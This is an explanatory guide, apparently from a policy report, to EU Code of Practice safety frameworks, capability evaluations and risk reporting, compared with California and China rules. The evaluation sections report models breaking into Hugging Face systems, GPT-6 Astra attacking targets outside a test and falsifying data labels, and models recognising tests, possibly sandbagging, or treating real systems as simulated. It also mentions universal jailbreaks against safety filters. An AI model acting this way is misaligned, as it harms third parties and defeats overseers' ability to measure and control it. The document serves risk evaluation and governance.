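Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), this is because only harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office could therefore find a signatory's risk assessment inadequate even if the signatory had followed the Code closely.

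Under the Code, a firm must have a confirmed framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. A framework is confirmed once everyone whose approval is required by the firm's own rules has approved it, so a draft does not meet the deadlines.

The small developer notified on 15 March, so its framework is due by 12 April and must reach the AI Office within five business days, by 19 April. If its 77-day training run began on 1 March, the run ends on 17 May, so the firm has to decide what it would consider too dangerous five weeks before it has a finished model to test. The two-week limit before release matters mainly when a firm notifies late, for example because extra training has pushed a nearly finished model over the threshold. The large developer will already have a framework from earlier models and only needs to update it.

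After release, a signatory must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The review covers whether the framework suits the models the firm expects to have over the next year. It must also list every time the firm departed from the framework, with the reasons. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

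### Identifying the risks

The framework describes how the firm will find and assess the risks of each model. Every signatory must cover four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure
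- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers

The firm must then look for other risks in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on incident records, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would have a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread at scale through the products built on the model. For each systemic risk, the firm writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

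Suppose the large developer finds that some users of its chatbot have become emotionally dependent on it. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, and the chatbot has millions of users. But people can also become dependent on much weaker models, so the firm might conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. But if it finds that better memory and more persuasive conversation make the problem worse, it should add the risk. Either way, it needs to record its reasoning, because the AI Office can ask for the record.

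Developers tend to consider only the standard list of risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

### Tiers, acceptance criteria and safeguards

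For each risk, the firm defines tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so the firm sets its next limit before reaching it. The firm can use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, but the four named risks always need tiers.

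The acceptance criteria set out what the firm will do with a model in each tier. For example, a firm might accept a tier 1 model without special safeguards, accept a tier 2 model only with safeguards that have passed a test, and refuse to release a tier 3 model. It has to justify why these rules keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable, since several acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one.

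The firm must apply its criteria with a safety margin, which in practice means acting before the test result reaches the tier. The margin is needed because the firm's measurements may understate the danger. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, users may find ways to make it more capable after release, and attackers may get past the safeguards.

In the framework, the firm must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the firm must state its assumptions. The forecast is useful mainly for planning, because a firm can fairly quickly train a model to refuse certain requests but needs much longer to build data centres that can resist a determined thief.

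For each tier, the framework describes the safeguards the firm would need. Some limit what users can do with the model, for example by filtering its inputs and outputs or restricting access to vetted customers. Others protect the weights from theft. The firm has to name the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders, a term the Code extends to AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company.

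The small developer can probably skip the protections against theft. The Code waives them for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and a model trained with 1.08×10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be more capable than the best of those.

The framework also sets points during development when the firm runs quicker tests, such as each time training compute doubles. It must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead. If the large developer gives a US agency early access and would delay a release at its request, the developer should disclose this to the AI Office in the framework.

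These rules apply to developing a model and using it internally, as well as to releasing it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a model it had kept for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A framework that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

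### One tier from definition to release

The large developer might handle cyber offence as follows (the figures are invented). Its previous model reached tier 2, meaning that it could break into badly maintained networks without human help. The firm defines the next tier like this:

*Tier 3: starting from the open internet and without human help, the model gains administrator control of a fully patched, monitored company network in at least 10% of attempts.*

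Tier 4 is the same as tier 3, but for the control systems of a power grid. None of the firm's models has reached tier 4. The definition of tier 3 specifies the starting point, the target, the amount of human help and the success rate, so two teams with the same results should agree on whether a model has reached it. The firm set the success rate at 10% because an attacker can easily try again, so a model that succeeds one time in ten is already a practical weapon.

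The firm's earlier models roughly doubled their success rates within six months of release, as users built better tools around them. To leave a safety margin, the firm therefore treats tier 3 as reached at a 5% success rate. Before training, it had forecast a 60% chance of reaching tier 3 within a year, so it had already begun building a system for vetting customers.

At tier 3, the firm considers a public release acceptable only if an outside team tries 300 times to get around the safeguards and never succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of no successes in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. No successes in 300 attempts therefore gives the firm roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

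The finished model, tested without safeguards, succeeds in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%. This is below the tier 3 threshold but above the 5% line, so the firm must treat the model as tier 3. With the safeguards on, the outside team gets past them in 4 of 300 attempts, so the firm can't release the model yet. Under the Code, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the start, reusing the parts that are still valid. It restricts the most dangerous functions to vetted security companies and adds a second filter for everyone else. The next 300 attempts all fail.

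The firm then releases the model through its paid interface. It doesn't publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. It still has to separately justify giving vetted customers the model's full abilities, by pointing to identity checks and logs of what those customers do.

The 1% success rate is the hardest part of the criterion to defend, because an attacker who could make 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. The criterion makes sense only if the firm also detects attackers and closes their accounts after a few tries, so the framework should require that too.

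### Responsibility inside the firm

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, a signatory divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this measure because it needs the most clarification, and turns it into a detailed checklist. The table shows arrangements that the Code presumes sufficient if they suit the risks of the signatory's models.

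| Responsibility | Task | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the firm manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to incidents | The executives in charge of research and products | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and assess risks | An executive who does not run research or products | At least one executive |
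| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team | The supervisory board, through periodic reviews |

The small developer qualifies for the lighter arrangements because it has fewer than 250 staff and at most €50 million in revenue. For a larger firm, the most important rule is that whoever monitors the risks must not run research or products, because the head of research usually wants to release the model and somebody at the same level needs to be free to object. The Code does not repeat this rule for small firms, so the small developer's technical director could apparently be responsible for the risks and also monitor them. The developer would do better to give the monitoring to its legal or finance director, with help from a technical expert.

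The people responsible also need staff, money, information and compute. Thorough testing uses chips that the research team wants for training, so a risk officer without a guaranteed share of compute may get only what is left over. The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture and suggests anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

The framework should name the person or committee that decides on a release, and anyone who can veto it. The four responsibilities don't determine who makes that decision, and the firm has to describe in the Model Report how it was made.

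### The framework that California requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework covers many of the same topics as the Code's: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of the weights, internal governance and the risks of internal use.

| | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four named risks, and any others the firm identifies | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
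| Tiers | Measurable, with at least one that the model hasn't reached | The firm describes its own thresholds, which may have tiers |
| Readers | The AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with limited redactions |
| Updates | Review at least every 12 months; the AI Office gets changes within five business days | Review at least once a year; the public gets material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
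| Departing from the framework | The firm records it in its next review | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It leaves out manipulation, so the large developer needs at least one more set of tiers for the EU.

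The penalty gives California's law more force, but it may also discourage precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A prosecutor could easily show that the large developer had released its model after 4 break-ins in 300 attempts when its framework allowed none, but would find it much harder to prove a violation by a firm that had promised only "appropriate safeguards". The Code encourages precision by requiring measurable tiers, and a developer subject to both regimes will find it difficult to give the AI Office exact limits while publishing vague ones.

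### How frameworks go wrong

The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores measure what the companies had promised in writing by 2025, which may differ from what they did, against a demanding benchmark. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved a good deal by copying their competitors.

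The most common fault is vagueness. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Suppose the large developer had written that it would consider further safeguards if a model significantly increased the risk of severe cyberattacks. The 14 successes in 200 attempts would not then have required it to take any action.

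Several companies also measured risk relative to what competitors' models already made possible. This is reasonable for a single release, since a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But if every company does this, they can justify each risky release by pointing to the one before it.

The frameworks were often unclear about who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. If nobody is assigned to rule on an ambiguous tier, the developer will tend to choose the one that keeps the release on schedule.

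Stelling and colleagues found that some companies have also made their commitments less specific or less strict over time without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons to change a limit, such as better tests, but outsiders can't tell a justified change from backsliding unless the company explains it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 as the first safety framework of its kind, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of evaluation was too immature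 to show clearly whether a model had crossed some of its thresholds, and that governments had not taken the action it had hoped for.

The first argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little to slow the others. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and the pledge was meant to bind the company when stopping would hurt its business. If a company can drop such a limit once keeping it would hurt its business, regulators and the public should not rely on it much.

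The laws allow these changes but make them more visible. In California, a developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Code is stricter: a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it is still bound by this rule. But each signatory writes its own criteria, so the rule's effect depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge weak ones.

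### China's assessment and filing before launch

China checks a model before the public can use it. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, whatever the provider's revenue or training compute. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

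TC260-003, a technical document published by the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, explains what to assess. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of people's rights. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

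Providers file through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The national administration publishes a list of the services that have completed the process, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. This is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence because the authorities can test the model themselves and send the application back. The large developer can release a model in the EU once it judges the risks acceptable, but in China it would have to wait for the authorities to accept its filing.

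## Running capability evaluations that count as evidence

A developer with a safety framework has to find out whether its model has reached any of the framework's limits. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to evaluate a model with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. Article 55 doesn't prescribe particular tests, sample sizes or pass marks. The Code of Practice explains in some detail how to run the tests, but each signatory sets its own pass marks through the tiers in its framework. California, New York and Illinois also leave the methods to the developer.

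### What the Code asks for

A signatory tests its model for every systemic risk it has identified, including the four that all frameworks must cover. Under the European Commission's text, the tests cover the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and access allow) and effects. A model that breaks into company networks only on request poses a misuse risk. If it sometimes does so unprompted, it also poses a loss-of-control risk, which a test of hacking skill alone would miss.

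The Code's example methods range from question sets to human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of tasks tends to reveal only the problems its designers expected.

The Code also defines what it means by a rigorous evaluation:

- Internal validity: the result is accurate for the test itself. A firm can support this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data.
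- External validity: the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. The firm documents how the test environment differs from the real one.
- Reproducibility: other people can get the same result with the same data, code and conditions.

Methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A firm that only copies its competitors' usual tests may therefore fall short.

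The testing team needs people who know how to evaluate models and people who know the risk, such as virologists for biological weapons. Having a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having three years of relevant work experience suggests that someone is suitably qualified. The team also needs enough compute to repeat long runs, and engineers who can spot software faults that lower the score. It must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and its activations (the values inside the network as it runs).

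The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for testing most risks with most methods. The small developer's training run ends on 17 May 2027, so if it starts testing the next day, it needs until about 14 June, ignoring public holidays. It can test for several risks at once only if it has the experts, and a firm of 120 people is unlikely to employ specialists in all four risks. The large developer can hire specialists more easily, but its research and product teams will be waiting for the results.

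### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that has the skill for a task may still fail it because the prompt was unclear, it had no suitable tools, it ran out of time or it refused. The Code requires evaluators to reduce the risk of underestimating the model, for example by changing the prompts, tools or running time, or by fine-tuning the model.

The Code sets two minimum levels of effort for testers. They must match what the relevant misusers could achieve and how customers will use the model, including with similar tools. The first level depends heavily on how the model is released. A criminal who can only send prompts to the large developer's paid interface can't retrain the model. If the small developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can train the refusals away, so its testers should do the same before measuring the model's capabilities.

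### External evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified external evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through their management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The definition doesn't rule out payment, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it.

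The evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and a secure way to handle information. The developer gives the evaluator adequate access, time and resources. It may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. This restriction protects the test, because a developer that kept the questions could train later models on them.

A firm can go without an external evaluator if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody, the firm must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The small developer could open its call when it notifies the Commission in March, two months before training ends. It can also ask the AI Office for help, though the AI Office doesn't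 have to give any.

### Models as safe as one already assessed

The Code relieves a signatory of some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

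The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

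With this relief, the firm still has to evaluate the model, but it doesn't need external evaluators before release, doesn't have to give outside researchers free access afterwards, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the firm has six months to find another or to do everything it skipped.

The large developer can use the relief for smaller, cheaper versions of models it has already assessed. The small developer will find this harder because its own earlier models are weaker than the new one, so it needs another firm's model as a reference. The Code presumes that a signatory knows enough about that model only if it has the weights and all the other information it would need to assess the model itself. Published weights don't reveal the training data or how the developer tested its safeguards. The small developer therefore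 needs a well-documented open model, preferably from a provider willing to answer questions and confirm that the AI Office has its Model Report.

Anthropic has used similar reasoning under its own safety policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model has no new worrying alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already assessed as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also relies on the existence of more capable models, but rates the new model's alignment risk higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Benchmark scores alone can't justify the relief, because a model can be weaker than the reference model and still behave worse than its predecessors.

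The rule has two weaknesses. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code. Small increases can also add up, because a model that has completed its own assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one. A firm that wants a convincing argument should keep comparing new models with the original reference.

### One evaluation from scenario to conclusion

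The large developer's new model gained administrator control of a company network in 14 of 200 attempts. That 7% success rate is above the 5% at which the firm acts and below the 10% that defines its tier 3 for cyber offence. The firm might have got this result as follows.

The evaluation starts with a threat scenario in which a small criminal group without expert hackers buys access to the model, uses it to attack a company and demands a ransom. The group can't retrain the model, but it can download free tools and try many prompts. The testers use these details to work out how much effort they have to match.

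For the task, the firm builds 20 simulated company networks, each with a secret file that only an administrator can read. It cuts them off from the internet, because models have broken out of such tests into real systems. It plans ten attempts on each network. The 5% and 10% limits were in the framework before training began, so nobody can change them after seeing the results.

In a first trial, the model succeeds in 2 of 200 attempts. The testers read the transcripts and find that it refused in 60 attempts and ran out of time in 45. They switch to a version without refusal training, add standard security tools and let each attempt run for a day instead of two hours. The model now succeeds 14 times.

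The testers count an attempt as a success only if the model submits the contents of the secret file. They read all 14 successful transcripts to check that the model didn't exploit a mistake in the test. They also read a sample of the failures and rerun any attempt that crashed.

The firm then compares the new model's results with those of professional security testers and of its previous model. The testers, given a week for each network, gain control of 9 of the 20, so the networks are difficult but breakable. The previous model, rerun with the same new tools, succeeds in 3 of 200 attempts. Its original score came from older tools, so using that score would have mixed improvements in the model with any from the tools.

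The measured success rate is 7%. If all 200 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 11%, so the firm couldn't rule out a true rate above 10%. But attempts on the same network aren't independent, because a network with one serious weakness may fall again and again. Suppose the successes came from five networks, with 6, 3, 2, 2 and 1 each. The effective sample size is roughly

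n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of attempts, m is the number of attempts per network, and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same network. Here ρ is about 0.28, which gives 200 / 3.52, or about 57 independent attempts. The interval widens to between 3% and 17%. If ρ stayed the same, two attempts on each of 100 networks would have been worth about 156 independent attempts, so the firm should build more networks next time.

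The firm can now conclude: "Using tools available to a small criminal group, the model gained control of simulated company networks in 7% of attempts (95% interval 3% to 17%). We treat it as tier 3." It should add that the test didn't cover attackers who can retrain the model.

### What no successes can prove

Developers often want to show that a model can't do something, or that nobody can get past its safeguards. A test with no successes looks like strong evidence, but its strength depends on the number of attempts. The calculation for the large developer's 300 attempts on its safeguards works for any number n. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

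p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 20 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, and with none in 100 it is about 3%. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a firm that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

The firm should base its sample size on the number of attempts it expects a real attacker to get. At a 3% success rate, 50 independent attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success.

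The bound covers only chance variation. It assumes that the test resembles a real attack and that the testers try as hard as a real attacker would. Three thousand failures with a poor prompt are little evidence of how often a good prompt would fail.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes in unusual detail how the company turned test results into a classification. Under OpenAI's own framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company used four sets of questions on laboratory work as indicators.

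| Test | Questions | OpenAI's bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 60 | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
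| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four bars once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company treated the model as High. OpenAI called this a precaution, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and said studies with people in real laboratories might change the conclusion. The bars are also rough, because the 80th percentile of 12 experts depends on two or three people's scores.

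OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for the higher Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts and fully automated work. Astra scored below the bar on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, where the bar was 0.60.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. At that level, a suitably equipped model can find unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI still released the model, but the finding changed the conditions of release. The company encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all internal use involving tools, and paused internal work that didn't comply. It also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers who use the model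 with tools.

Two outside organisations tested how Astra behaves. One, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave it difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access. Clearer instructions helped a great deal, but the 95% confidence interval for the second result is about 0.05% to 1.4%, so a customer who runs thousands of such tasks should still expect some violations.

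Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested Astra in six environments. In one, a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for the whole evaluation, compared with the 20 business days in the Code. It warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the time was short and the model often recognised it was being tested.

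Anthropic responds to dangerous abilities partly by releasing versions of a model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that does this needs evidence about both versions, because a test of Fable's safeguards does not show what a Mythos customer can do.

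### Voluntary testing by governments

Government institutes can offer expertise that few private evaluators have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of the filters that screen for harmful requests. The institutes found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

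The UK institute has no regulation to enforce and tests models by agreement. In September 2026 its access came into doubt. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, and American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

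The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its independence is in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary testing framework covers models' hacking capabilities. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but disclosed neither the testing metrics nor a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely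 on institutional faith, without verifiable evidence. If a test's metrics are secret, the public has to take its results on that kind of faith.

A government institute can apparently serve as an external evaluator under the Code, because the definition requires independence from the developer but not from politicians. But a large developer should also have a private evaluator under contract. If a government withdrew permission a week before release, a developer relying only on the institute would have to show the AI Office that it had searched early for alternatives.

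### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers. Apollo found signs of this recognition in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 showed such signs in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI pointed out that Astra might attack outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated. If so, the 60 violations in 499 runs would overstate the danger. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that mistakes real systems for a test is dangerous even if it would behave well when it knew they were real.

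The best solution is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned being in a test more often in its reasoning (9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol), which could have explained its better behaviour. But when OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

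That is good evidence that open recognition doesn't account for the improvement, but it doesn't rule out recognition that the model never writes down. The simulation was also imperfect. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation and scoring can reverse the conclusion about a model's knowledge, as happened with OpenAI's 60 questions on hands-on laboratory work. Astra scored 63.3%, well below the bar of 80%, but it had declined to answer a large share of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

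Counting every refusal as correct somewhat overstates Astra's score, because it would have got some of those answers wrong. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have scored about 86% and still passed. But with only 60 questions, the 95% interval around 86% extends below the bar.

A more direct solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did this for three of its four tests at the Critical level. This version scored 0.35 on the protein test, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.40, and did slightly better than the ordinary model on the other two. It remained below the threshold on all three, so refusals probably weren't hiding a dangerous ability in those tests.

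OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on capability, since better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs could raise the scores. It also found that it probably couldn't reliably detect it if Astra deliberately underperformed. The framework's safety margin allows for some underestimation, but developers should also report how scores changed as testers put in more effort. If the last week of work still raised the score, the testers probably haven't reached the model's limit.

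### Tests that no longer discriminate

A test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one once both score close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure AI research and software engineering, may also be approaching this point for the most capable models.

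A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a tier, which is often enough to require safeguards, but it can't show that the model is still below the next tier. If the large developer's next model broke into all 20 simulated company networks, the firm would know that the model was past tier 3 but not whether it could attack a power grid.

The obvious remedy is to replace tests before they stop being useful. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests. At the Critical level, it retired two tests and introduced three new ones based on unpublished experimental data, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Astra's scores on the new tests leave plenty of room for improvement.

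New tests raise a different problem, because nobody knows where to set their thresholds. OpenAI set thresholds for its three new tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult. A firm introducing new tests should run them alongside the old ones on at least one model, as OpenAI did, so that readers can compare the results.

### The tested version and the released version

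Developers often keep changing a model and its safeguards until the day of release, and sometimes afterwards. Apollo, for example, tested a near-final version of Astra. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and noted in the changelog two days later that the original text had described an initial version of one set of safeguards. Developers can also misconfigure a test. OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health tests for this reason on 22 September, nearly three weeks after Astra's release.

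Even an unchanged system can perform very differently in a new place. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude models run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, Anthropic improved the models and added a second AI agent as the "CEO", and the business did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The paper argues that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumption that a model's risks stay relatively stable after release, and that this assumption fits agents badly.

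The Code deals with part of the problem by defining a model broadly. An assessment should cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. For each test, the developer should record the exact model version, instructions, tools and active safeguards. It should then repeat a small part of the evaluation on the final version. If the large developer's model succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts on the simulated networks in the main test, but the released model succeeded in 12 of 40, the developer would know that something important had changed and that it had to test the model again.

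## Writing the risk report

A developer has to write up its test results for readers with different needs. A company building on the model needs to know what the model can do and how to connect to it, and the AI Office needs enough evidence to challenge the decision to release. The public gets a shorter account, and state agencies get summaries of the risks from using models in-house. The small developer has to write three documents, all for the EU. The large developer has to write the same three, plus a transparency report that can serve all three states and a summary on internal use every three months.

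### Contents, readers and deadlines

| Document | Main contents | Reader | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (EU, every general-purpose model) | Intended tasks, architecture, size, training process and data, compute, energy use | AI Office; firms building on the model get a shorter version | Ready at release; the AI Office gets it on request, other firms within 14 days of asking | No |
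| Training-content summary (EU, every general-purpose model) | Main sources of the training data | Public | At release | Yes |
| Model Report (EU, systemic risk) | The model, its risks and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | A summary, where necessary |
| Transparency report (California, New York, Illinois) | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Public | Before or at deployment | Yes |
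| Internal-use summary (the same states, large developers) | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | State agency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Audit report (Illinois, large developers, from 2028) | Whether the developer complied with the act | Public, state agency, Attorney General | Within 30 days of receiving it | Yes, with redactions |

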